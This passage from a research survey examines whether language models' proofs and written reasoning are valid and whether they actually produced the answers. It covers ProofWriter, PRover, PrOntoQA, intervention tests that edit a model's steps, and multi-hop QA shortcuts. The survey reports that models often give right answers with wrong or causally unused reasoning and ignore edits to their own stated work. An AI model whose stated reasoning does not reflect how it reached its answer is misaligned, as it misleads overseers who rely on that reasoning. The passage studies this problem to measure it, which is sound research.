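Across all four sets, the system changed 378 answers. Of these changes, 326 were correct, 19 replaced a correct "uncertain" with a wrong answer, and 33 replaced one wrong answer with another. Contradictory formulas caused 41 of the 52 bad changes, because the prover could prove anything from them.

One ProverQA problem says that anyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. The "or" is meant to exclude people who do both. Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box and state that she can't express herself, which is consistent if she also brings joy to adults. GPT-5 Nano translated the "or" as inclusive, so the formulas implied both that Michelle can express herself and that she can't. The prover derived from this contradiction that Michelle is creative, although the original premises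 imply that she is not.

Since the prover tries the hypothesis before its negation, contradictory formulas always produce the answer "true". This was correct by luck in another 28 cases. Canoğlu and Qara calculate that refusing to change an answer when the formulas conflict would raise the share of correct changes on ProverQA from 78% to 96%. It would also lower overall accuracy by 1.5 points, because the system would lose the answers it got right by luck, but this would be worthwhile for a reader who wants to rely on the proofs.

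### Proofs written directly in a formal language

When a problem is already in formal notation, it doesn't have to be translated, so translation errors can't occur. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use such problems in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that test how well models write proofs, check them and reconstruct missing parts. Many of the tasks use NDL, a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt, and others use equations. A program checks each proof, ignoring minor slips in notation and identifying the first real error.

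Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released since late 2024. On a basic proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. These five models date from 2025. By May 2026, the strongest models did well on several basic tasks, but no model could solve the hardest tasks.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models writing long proofs often made invalid inferences that they correctly rejected when asked about them separately. Even the best models did this, so a model's score at judging isolated steps may overstate how reliable its own proofs are. The models' plans for a proof were also often much better than the steps they wrote to carry them out. A theorem prover can locate the invalid steps and return them for repair. The tasks use abstract symbols, so the size of the effect could be different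 in ordinary English.

### A valid proof of the same theorem by another route

A formal proof can differ from the written argument even when the premises and conclusion are translated accurately. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the proposition in Euclid's *Elements* that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides.

Euclid argues by contradiction. If one side were longer, one could cut off a piece equal to the shorter side. This would create a smaller triangle inside the original one, and an earlier proposition would make the two triangles equal, which is absurd. Mao and colleagues compare three formal proofs of the proposition in Lean, another program that checks proofs:

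- The first compares the triangle with its mirror image. It is valid but uses none of Euclid's steps.
- The second, from an earlier project called LeanEuclid, has the outline of Euclid's argument. But a single automated command replaces many of his sentences, and it may reach the result in a different way.
- The third has a formal step for each of Euclid's assertions, in the same order.

Lean accepts all three proofs and doesn't distinguish between them. Passing Lean's check shows that the proposition is true given the axioms, but only the third proof tests whether Euclid's own reasoning works. Similarly, if a prover may use all the premises to derive an entailment tree's hypothesis, as it did for Bob, its success doesn't show that the steps in the tree are valid.

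Mao and colleagues call the third proof "faithful" because it follows the written argument. (Whether a model reached its answer through the argument it wrote is a separate question.) Their system, Pistis, matches each assertion in the text to a formal step. A program checks the order of the steps and the use of cited propositions, but human experts have to check that each formula means the same as its sentence. The match can't be perfect, because a formal proof has to fill gaps in the original.

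If Pistis can't prove a step, it looks for a counterexample or tries to prove the opposite. Mao and colleagues found at least 52 gaps this way in the proofs of the 92 propositions in the first three books of the *Elements*. In two of them, the translated text cites the wrong proposition, an error that a proof by another route could have hidden.

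## When the answer is right, is the proof right, and did it produce the answer?

A theorem prover can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the proof helped produce the answer. A system can also give a right answer with a wrong proof. Wrong proofs are easier to count than unused ones, at least on artificial problems, where a program can work out the correct answer and all the correct proofs.

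### Proofs get worse with depth while answers do not

Tafjord and colleagues compared the all-at-once version of ProofWriter with PRover on RuleTaker questions, after training on depths up to 5.

| Depth | PRover: correct answers | ProofWriter: correct answers | PRover: correct proofs | ProofWriter: correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
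| 2 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 80.5% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 65.1% | 86.4% |

PRover and ProofWriter both answer almost perfectly at every depth, but their proofs get steadily worse as depth increases. A proof counts as correct only if the answer is also right, so answer accuracy minus proof accuracy gives the share of questions with a right answer and a wrong proof. At depth 5, this share is 34% for PRover and 13% for ProofWriter.

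When PRover's proof is correct, its answer is almost always right too. Saha and colleagues scored its proofs with and without also requiring a right answer, and the two scores differed by at most 0.1 points at any depth. But when PRover's answer is right at depth 5, its proof is still wrong about a third of the time.

PRover also needed much less training data to answer well than to write good proofs. With 30,000 training questions, it answered 97.8% of the test questions correctly, but gave both a correct answer and a correct proof for only 72.4%. With 70,000, the figures were 99.3% and 87.1%. A random guess between true and false is right half the time, while a depth-5 proof is correct only if all of its roughly seven links are.

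### What an exact match can and cannot show

On EntailmentBank, a valid tree can score zero because it differs from the annotator's. RuleTaker largely avoids this problem because its data include every possible proof of each provable statement, and a system gets credit for matching any of them. A low score on RuleTaker is therefore better evidence of faulty proofs.

The scoring is still strict, since a proof with six of its seven links correct scores the same as one with none. PRover found six of the seven links in a depth-5 proof on average, but most of its failed proofs probably missed more than one link. If that average includes the 65% of proofs that had every link right, the others averaged only about four correct links.

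Saha and colleagues also examined the depth-5 proofs that used the wrong set of facts and rules. In 42% of them, PRover left out something necessary and added nothing. In 25%, it included everything necessary but added something extra. Leaving out a necessary fact breaks the argument, but an irrelevant extra fact may do little harm, so requiring an exact match is too strict for some of these proofs.

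The comparison is too lenient in another respect, because it ignores the intermediate conclusions. ProofWriter could cite the right fact and rule for "Charlie is kind", write "Charlie is cold" as the conclusion, and still get full credit.

### Asking the model about its own steps

Tafjord and colleagues found a much larger gap between answers and proofs when they tested ProofWriter on deeper problems than it had trained on. These are the results for depth 5 after training on depths up to 3:

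| | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| All at once: correct answers | 72.9% | 93.7% |
| All at once: correct proofs | 27.4% | 35.1% |
| All at once: proofs both correct and verified | 13.8% | 16.4% |
| Iterative: correct answers | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Iterative: correct proofs | 87.8% | 86.4% |

In the open-world setting, the all-at-once version answered at least 58% of the questions correctly without giving a correct proof. Answering carried over to deeper problems much better than writing proofs did.

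The "verified" row comes from a test that gives the model each proof step as a separate question. To check the first step of Charlie's proof, a program would give ProofWriter only "Charlie is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind", and test whether the model infers that Charlie is kind. It would then test whether the model infers that Charlie is young, given that he is kind and that kind people are young. The proof passes if the model confirms every step.

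ProofWriter is almost always right about such short questions, so if it rejects a step in a proof that cites the right facts and rules, the proof probably contains a wrong intermediate conclusion. Nearly all the proofs scored as correct passed this test at depth 3, but only about half did at depth 5. When the model was trained on depths up to 5, almost all of them passed at depth 5 too.

The test is incomplete in a closed world, where a step may depend on the absence of a fact, because the two cited sentences can't show that a fact is missing from the whole theory. Tafjord and colleagues also point out that a proof can fail the test and still be right.

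They did not need to run the test on the iterative version. It builds each proof from steps the model has already taken one at a time, so they count its proofs as verified by definition.

The recent models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested showed a similar conflict between their proofs and their separate judgments. Such tests can reveal that a model contradicts itself, but passing them doesn't show that the proof produced the answer, because a model could agree with every step of a proof it wrote after settling on the answer.

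### Turning written reasoning back into logic

PRover and ProofWriter learned to write proofs in a fixed notation, whereas a general-purpose model usually writes its reasoning as ordinary sentences. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, created PrOntoQA to check such reasoning automatically. One problem includes these sentences:

```
Each cat is a carnivore.
Every carnivore is not herbivorous.
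Carnivores are mammals.
Fae is a cat.
True or false: Fae is not herbivorous.
```

The correct reasoning is that Fae is a cat, so she is a carnivore and therefore not herbivorous. The model first gets eight worked examples of such reasoning. All the sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate the model's sentences back into logical formulas and test whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

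The program classifies each step in three ways:

- **Validity.** Concluding that every carnivore is a cat is invalid. Concluding that every cat is a mammal is valid, but it combines two general rules, which the reference proofs never do. Saparov and He call such a step "broadly valid".
- **Size.** Going from "Fae is a cat" directly to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but skips the step that she is a carnivore.
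- **Usefulness.** Concluding that Fae is a mammal is also "misleading", because it doesn't help to show that she is not herbivorous.

A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads from the given facts to the conclusion. The strictest score allows only steps that the reference proof would contain. The most lenient score also allows skipped steps and broadly valid ones. Invalid steps elsewhere in the text don't affect either score.

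Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each on models from the GPT-3 family. Answer accuracy correlated with the most lenient proof score but barely correlated with the strictest one. They concluded that answer accuracy is an appropriate measure of reasoning on this test.

That conclusion is about averages. If a model gets 80% of the answers right and writes acceptable proofs for 80% of the questions, some of its right answers may still come with bad proofs. The experiments also used models from 2022, and only one of them did better than chance.

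That model, text-davinci-002, rarely took invalid steps. On the longest problems with made-up words, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. Its failed proofs most often first went wrong at a valid but misleading step, after which it might not return to the correct proof.

The model did much better when the statements were true of real animals than when they were false or used made-up words. Its accuracy on true statements also did not fall between three-step and five-step problems. Saparov and He attribute this to the model's general knowledge, which let it skip steps. A model that already knows that cats are mammals can answer correctly without following the chain of facts in the problem.

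### Right answers with flawed reasoning in newer models

Estimates for newer models vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as flaws. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 pieces of reasoning by three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and counts a piece as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on the study's own scale.

| Model | ARC (school science) | GSM8K (school math) | HotpotQA |
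|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 44.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.4% | 62.7% | 83.8% |

The percentages are shares of the correct answers, so on HotpotQA most right answers from all three models came with flawed reasoning. But the rates depend on the threshold, and a more lenient one would lower them. Qwen-2.5-7B may also do badly because it writes longer explanations, which leave more room for mistakes.

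The figure was much lower in the theorem-prover check by Wang and colleagues, where the written statements failed to prove a correct answer in only about a tenth of attempts. This rate may not apply to everyday questions, because the problems were artificial and the model had trained on similar ones. Reasoning with some errors in it could also pass the check.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) includes a manual check of ten outputs from a model called Outcome-CoT. Eight contained an invalid deduction, one misread a premise and one was completely correct. Of ten outputs from the paper's proposed system, five contained an invalid deduction. The check covered only the reasoning, so it does not show how often a right answer came with a wrong proof.

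### Two meanings of "faithful"

A model may write a perfect proof of a right answer without having used that proof to produce the answer. Researchers often call a proof "faithful" if it helped produce the answer, but some use the word for a different property.

In their work on Entailer, Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning faithful if "the answer follows from the reasoning". This is a relation between two pieces of text, so a reader can check it without knowing anything about the system. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) instead calls written reasoning faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, so faithfulness in this sense depends on cause and effect inside the system.

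Whether a proof is correct and whether it produced the answer are separate questions. If a model chooses "belt buckle" and then writes a good tree about magnets, the tree is correct but did not produce the answer. Entailer's argument that cooking requires building a fire is invalid, but it did produce the system's answer, which was wrong.

Other authors use the word to mean that a model's steps follow a prescribed method. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025), for example, tests whether the steps include everything in a reference proof and come in the required order. A model could pass this test and still have reached the answer some other way.

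### When the design settles the matter

In some systems, the design alone shows whether the proof could have caused the answer. PRover's answer classifier doesn't receive the proof as input, so the proof can't have caused the answer. The model computes the two separately from the same vectors, which is why they usually agree.

Saha and colleagues' experiments support this. When they removed the parts of PRover that build proofs, answer accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 99.3% for the full system. They suggest that a different design could predict the answer from the proof.

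Training on proofs did help PRover answer unfamiliar questions, though. After training only on depth 0, it was about 15 points more accurate than RuleTaker's original model on a test with depths up to 5. Learning to write proofs can therefore improve a model's answers, even when the proof of a particular answer has no effect on that answer.

The all-at-once version of ProofWriter writes its answer before the proof, so the written proof can't influence the answer. The model might work through similar steps internally before it writes anything, but the proof isn't evidence that it did. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof may not show the steps the model would actually take.

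In the iterative version, by contrast, the answer depends on the steps, because a program looks for the hypothesis among the conclusions the model has derived. Tafjord and colleagues therefore call these proofs faithful rather than explanations made up afterward.

Answers of "unknown" are an exception because they come with no proof. The model may answer "unknown" because nothing more follows or because it stopped too soon.

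### Do the cited facts produce the conclusion?

Sanyal and colleagues agree that ProofWriter's iterative version works one step at a time, but they dispute that each step is faithful, because the model generates each conclusion before the fact and rule that support it.

To test this, they gave the model only the sentences needed for a step and then added others one by one. When they had added one sentence, about Steve, the model concluded that Dave is quiet but cited a fact about Chris. With five sentences in the input, it drew the same conclusion but cited the fact that Steve is blue.

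Neither citation supports a conclusion about Dave, so the cited sentences did not determine what the model wrote. But Sanyal and colleagues chose theories on which the model had failed, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

A model can select the relevant facts internally before it writes the first word of a conclusion. Writing the conclusion before the proof therefore leaves open whether the proof matches the reasoning that produced the answer.

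Tafjord and colleagues' own figures suggest that mismatches may occur on familiar theories too. In the open world, the iterative version can answer a depth-5 question correctly only by deriving the hypothesis or its negation. It answered 98.8% of these questions correctly, but only 86.4% of its proofs were correct. So in at least 12% of cases, the model derived the right sentence but the recorded proof was wrong. Steps that reach the right conclusion but cite the wrong sentences would cause this, though other errors could contribute.

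FaiRR's composing model receives only the selected rule and facts, so it can't use other facts from the input that the proof leaves out. It could still draw on patterns from its training, and the proof doesn't show why the other two models selected that rule and those facts. Both receive the hypothesis, so they may select sentences for their resemblance to it.

FaiRR therefore has the stronger claim to faithfulness within each step, while both systems take their final answer from the conclusions they have derived.

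### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

A general-purpose model can write out its reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it. Researchers test for this with interventions, in which they change the reasoning and have the model answer again. If the answer depends on a step, a change to that step that matters to the solution should change the answer in a predictable way. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes.

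Suppose a model writes that Charlie is kind, that he is therefore young, and that he is therefore quiet. An experimenter could change the second statement to "Charlie is not young" and let the model continue. If it still answers that Charlie is quiet, it may have ignored the new statement, detected that the new statement contradicts the theory, or found another proof that doesn't need that step. Some RuleTaker questions have thousands of proofs, so changing a step that the model did use may not change its answer.

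Deleting "Charlie is blue" from the theory could show that the answer depends on that fact, but not that the model used the written proof to get from the fact to the answer. For example, PRover's answer could change after the deletion even though its answer classifier never receives the proof.

The results also depend on whether the later steps are kept, removed or replaced. If they are kept, they still contain the original conclusions and may lead the model back to its first answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes them in tests on PrOntoQA and two other sets of problems. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), the model writes new steps to follow the false one. This is closer to how a model normally works, but it also lets the model correct the false step.

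Almost any damage to the text may confuse a model and change its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore makes changes that should lead to one particular new answer. A switch to that answer is much better evidence that the model used the step than a switch to some other wrong answer.

### Edits with a known correct result

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of these tests for which detailed figures are available. It uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate work into an answer. In one, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false and adding up the points. If the researchers change a two-point statement from true to false, the grade should fall by two points.

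They first checked whether each model's answer followed from its own intermediate work, which is close to Entailer's meaning of "faithful". They then corrected the work if it was wrong or introduced an error if it was right, left the original question in place, and asked for a new answer. The table gives the average for twelve models and the results for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

| Task and intermediate work | Average: answer follows before the edit | Average: follows before and after | Qwen3-235B: before the edit | Qwen3-235B: before and after |
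|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers, with a list of marked statements | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Checking claims, with answers to smaller questions | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against a table, with a database query | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output, with a record of its variables | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

A model's answer often followed from its original work but not from the edited version. Larger models did better at grading, which is hard to do without the marked statements. But on the programming task, Qwen3-235B was the most consistent model before the edit and among the least consistent afterward. Somov and colleagues suspect that strong models can work out the output directly from the program, without using the record they have written.

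Ignoring an edit is sometimes sensible. If the researchers change a variable's value in the record, the record becomes false, and a model that detects the error can still give the program's real output. A low score could therefore mean that the model checked its work against the question.

The corrected cases count against this as a full explanation. In those cases, the edited work leads to the right answer, so a model that checks its work should accept the edit. But most models followed the corrections less often than the introduced errors. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model had already made a mistake in the corrected cases and may have found those questions harder. Still, someone who corrects a step in a model's reasoning can't count on the model to correct its answer.

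Some failures may also be arithmetic errors, because a model can rely on its marks but add them up wrongly. Somov and colleagues tested this by having the model pass its work to a program that applies the rule, and the gap largely disappeared. Instructing the models more strongly to follow the edited work helped only a little, while training them to follow it helped substantially.

The external program's success fits the pattern in ProofWriter and FaiRR, where a program also determines the final answer from the derived conclusions. In such systems, the answer has to depend on the written steps. This is much harder to ensure when a model receives both the question and the steps, because how much it relies on each can vary.

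### How the choice of questions affects the result

Researchers often run intervention tests only on questions that the model answered correctly, to avoid confusing bad reasoning with an inability to solve the problem. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does this. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) shows that this restriction can raise the measured rate of faithfulness.

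Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After an edit, it changes its answer appropriately for 600 of those 800 questions and for 100 of the other 200. The rate is 75% for the questions it answered correctly but 70% for all of them. Pan and Pan derive a formula for the difference:

```
gap = covariance of A and C / share of correct answers

A = 1 if the answer changes appropriately after the edit, otherwise 0
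C = 1 if the original answer was correct, otherwise 0
```

The covariance measures how much more often the two outcomes occur together than they would if they were independent. Both occur for 60% of the questions, while independence would give 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%, so the covariance is 0.04. Dividing it by 0.80 gives the gap of 0.05, or five points.

Pan and Pan measured this gap on arithmetic problems, for which a program can work out the new correct answer after each edit. The gap was positive for all four models they tested. For GLM-5.3, it was 7.4 points on 1,000 problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for about 43% of that gap, and the rest is unexplained. The number of operations matters because it affects both how often the model is right and how often it responds properly to an edit.

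The higher figure is appropriate for someone who only wants to know about correct answers. It is misleading when researchers present it as a measure of the model's reasoning in general, or compare it with another model's figure for all questions.

There seem to be few published intervention results for current reasoning models with their long working switched on. Somov and colleagues switched it off in the Qwen3 models to make the comparison with other models fair. Models with it switched on also need a different test, because they may reach an answer before they start writing the tree. If an experimenter edits only the tree, the model can still take its answer from the earlier working.

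## Does writing a proof make multi-hop answers more accurate?

A proof can make an answer more accurate only if it played a part in producing the answer, and even then the model might have given the same answer without it. To measure the effect, researchers need to test the same model on the same questions, with and without proofs, using the same amount of computation. In Entailer's comparison, which used the same model and questions, the model was about as accurate with proofs as without them, although the proofs took far more computation.

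Comparisons between proof systems and direct answering should account for computation, because extra attempts can raise accuracy without any proof. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time, and its errors on repeated attempts are independent. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises its accuracy to 68%. A proof system that calls the model five times per question therefore has to score above 68% to show that the proofs help.

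A proof can help a model combine facts only if the question requires combining them, and many questions labeled "multi-hop" can be answered without combining facts.

### Answering from one paragraph

In the usual version of HotpotQA, each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and the intended reasoning combines facts from two of them. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a question about the former name of the animal that the Lomako Yokokala reserve protects. One paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and another says bonobos used to be called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can answer "pygmy chimpanzee" without finding out what the reserve protects.

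Min and colleagues trained a model that reads each paragraph separately and therefore can't combine facts from two paragraphs. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 67, compared with about 70 for the best systems on the public leaderboard at the time. The model still scored 52 when it received only five words of each question, starting from the question word.

People can take the same shortcut. When Min and colleagues withheld one of the two needed paragraphs, graduate students scored 82, compared with 87 for a group that had all ten paragraphs. The researchers then examined 100 questions of the type that links two paragraphs through a shared person or thing:

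- 27 required both hops.
- 35 had distractors too weak to prevent a shortcut, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 contained more information than necessary. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company has only one founder.
- 8 needed only one fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Harder distractors solved only part of the problem. Distractor paragraphs chosen to fool the one-paragraph model lowered its score from 67 to 47, but training the model on similar paragraphs raised its score to 60.

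### MuSiQue blocks the shortcuts

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. For example, it combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Before joining two questions for MuSiQue, the researchers hid the linking answer in the second one, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?" They discarded the pair if trained models could still answer that question from the paragraphs. They also discarded pairs whose first question the models could answer without any paragraph. As distractors, they used paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, and they kept the training questions from sharing facts with the test questions. A model limited to one paragraph scored 65 on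 HotpotQA but 32 on MuSiQue.

Trivedi and colleagues also explain why shortcuts become more useful to a model as the number of hops grows. Errors add up over hops as they do over the steps of a proof, so a model that gets each hop right 80% of the time would answer about 64% of two-hop questions correctly but only 41% of four-hop ones. A shortcut that goes straight to the last hop is equally likely to work however many hops come before it. If it works half the time, it is less accurate than full reasoning on two-hop questions but more accurate on four-hop ones.

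MuSiQue also provides a fairly direct comparison between models that answer the whole question at once and stepwise systems built from the same kinds of model. In the stepwise systems, one model splits the question into single-hop questions, and another answers them in order, inserting each answer into the next question. The table gives F1 scores for both approaches.

| Answering model | Validation questions: at once | Validation questions: in steps | Test questions: at once | Test questions: in steps |
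|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all the paragraphs | 42.3 | 45.6 | 40.7 | 46.4 |
| Selects a few paragraphs first | 47.3 | 49.8 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

Answering in steps scored 2.5 to 5.7 points higher in three comparisons and 3.3 points lower in the fourth. Only the stepwise systems had also trained on examples of correctly split questions. When the better stepwise system was given the correct single-hop questions instead of writing its own, its validation score rose by 9.4 points, so some of its errors came from planning the steps as well as from carrying them out.

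The better stepwise system's score fell as the number of hops grew, from 57.9 on two-hop questions to 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop questions. The model that read all the paragraphs and answered at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, so the stepwise system was ahead on two- and three-hop questions but behind on four-hop ones. This is the pattern the calculation above would predict if the stepwise system accumulates errors and the other model relies on shortcuts, though the two systems also differ in how they choose paragraphs.

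### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

A model can also fail a multi-hop question even when it knows every fact involved. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, call the rate of such failures the "compositionality gap". They found that as GPT-3 models got larger, they improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them, so the gap did not shrink.

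*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, and one of its questions is about the capital of Hamlet's country. The model has to go through two hops:

```
Hamlet's country       →  Denmark
capital of Denmark     →  Copenhagen
```

A typical mistake is to answer "Denmark", which completes the first hop but not the second. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 such chains. Qwen3-1.7B answered every single-hop question correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions. The other two models answered 12 and 11 of the combined questions correctly.

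Writing out the steps should help here. Once the model has written "Denmark", it only has to name Denmark's capital, which it can do. Press and colleagues found that a written chain of thought narrows the gap. Their method, self-ask, narrows it further by having the model write and answer follow-up questions before giving the final answer.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested newer models on tasks such as going from a book's title to its author's birth year. Each prompt contained ten examples but no explanation of the task. The gap, meaning the share of wrong combined answers among cases where the model got each hop right separately, fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and the two largest models did equally well.

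Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before answering, with models of the same generation that answer immediately.

| Developer | Answers immediately | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 49% | o4-mini: 18% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 41% | DeepSeek-R1: 31% |

Reasoning before answering seems to help considerably, but the paired models also differ in other ways. Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that the cause of o4-mini's improvement is hard to identify because OpenAI has not published how the model works.

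Models do not always need written steps to answer multi-hop questions correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 (3B) by translating the vectors at each layer into words. When the model correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared partway through the layers, but when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually did not appear. The model seems to have gone directly from the film to the year, so a proof that named the director would have included a step the model did not use.

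### Selection-Inference chains the steps

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) used a general-purpose language model, with five worked examples and no further training, to answer questions through a chain of steps. One problem states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, among other facts, and asks what Emily is afraid of. Each step has two parts:

1. **Selection.** The model rates each available fact, and a program picks the one with the highest rating. It repeats this until it has enough facts for one inference. Here it picks the facts about Emily and wolves.
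2. **Inference.** The model receives only the selected facts, without the question, and writes "Emily is afraid of mice."

The program adds the conclusion to the available facts and repeats the cycle for a fixed number of steps. The last conclusion is the answer. As in FaiRR, the model that writes the conclusions can't use the problem's facts unless they were selected.

Creswell and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of problems, five from ProofWriter and five from bAbI, a collection of simple stories and puzzles. The table shows average accuracy for a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 280 billion.

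| Method | 7 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer directly | 2.9% | 31.2% |
| Picks the answer directly from a list | 57.3% | 51.5% |
| Writes a chain of thought, then the answer | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Selection-Inference, writes the answer | 58.8% | not tested |

The size of the gain from 2.9% to 58.8% depends on how answers were scored. A written answer had to match the reference word for word, so the smaller model may often have failed because it phrased its answer differently. When it could pick from a list, it scored only 1.5 points below Selection-Inference. That comparison favors the direct method, because a guess from a short list is often right. The real benefit is probably between these two differences.

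The comparison with chain of thought is fairer because both methods write their answers and learn from the same worked examples. Selection-Inference was 17 points more accurate with the same model, and it beat a model 40 times the size. But it calls the model many more times, and Creswell and colleagues did not give the other methods extra attempts to compensate.

### Deciding when the chain is complete

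Creswell and Shanahan (2022) extended the method in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, this time training separate 7-billion-parameter models for each task. They added a "halter", which checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question and, if so, picks the answer that best matches it. If the system reaches its step limit first, it outputs "Unknown". They also trained a model to rate partial chains, so that a search could follow several and keep the highest-rated.

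Creswell and Shanahan tested this system on ProofWriter and on a version of EntailmentBank in which the system has to choose the answer instead of explaining a given one.

| System | ProofWriter, all depths | ProofWriter, depth 5 | EntailmentBank, no distractors | EntailmentBank, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes proof and answer | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| One model writes the proof, halter answers | 79.9% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
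| The same, with search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-Inference, halter answers | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| The same, with search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

Every system in the table writes a proof, so the results don't show whether writing one helps. They do show that accuracy depends heavily on how a system uses its proof. Having a halter answer from the proof raised accuracy in three of the four columns, and adding search raised it further in all four. Separating selection from inference added less. On EntailmentBank with distractors, the full Selection-Inference system scored three points lower than the simpler proof writer with search, though the latter made up facts in 40% of the problems.

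At depth 5, the model that writes both proof and answer scored well without search mostly by guessing. When Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from ProofWriter problems and left only the rules, the model still answered 61.2% correctly, barely less than with the facts. Selection-Inference fell to 29.5% because it answered "Unknown" for 69.7% of these unsolvable problems. Accuracy counts every "Unknown" as wrong, so a system can score higher by guessing.

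### A tree for questions about text and images

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering*, report a test that comes closer to removing the proof. Their system answers questions that combine text, tables and images:

1. It retrieves evidence, and GPT-3.5 splits the question into smaller ones, each tied to one piece of evidence.
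2. A model that can interpret images answers the questions about pictures, and GPT-3.5 turns all the answers into short factual sentences.
3. GPT-3.5 arranges the useful sentences in a tree and writes the intermediate conclusions, leaving a placeholder for the answer at the root.
4. A smaller trained model reads the tree, picks the facts it considers relevant and gives an answer.
5. GPT-3.5 uses those facts and that answer to build a better tree, and the smaller model trains again on the result.

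On MultimodalQA, the full system's answers exactly matched the reference 68.2% of the time, compared with 65.3% without the tree. Removing the tree lowered the rate more on questions that combine different kinds of source (from 64.7% to 58.2%) than on the others (from 69.8% to 67.5%).

The tree therefore seems to help, but removing it may also change which model gives the answer, because the system then passes the evidence and smaller questions straight to GPT-3.5. Changing other parts of the system lowered accuracy about as much, to 64.8% when the system did not split the question and to 65.2% when the image model described pictures without using the smaller questions.

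The questions also leave little room for a tree to help. Zhang and colleagues count only about 11% that need three or more hops, and about 1% once they exclude simple comparisons. Much of the tree's benefit may come from filtering out irrelevant evidence, which they give as one of its main purposes.

### Longer problems and newer models

Even reasoning models become less accurate as problems grow. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using arithmetic word problems that are generated from proof trees and are tedious for a person but not hard. A typical sentence states how many apples one person has relative to another, or that two people swap their apples.

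With a varied mix of sentences, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 70% of the problems at depth 3 and 15% at depth 9. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each solved 55% at depth 9. These scores are generous because a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right.

Malek and colleagues also added irrelevant people to the problems, along with sentences about things such as how generous somebody is. The table shows the share of problems solved.

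| Irrelevant people | Irrelevant sentences | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 58% | 50% |
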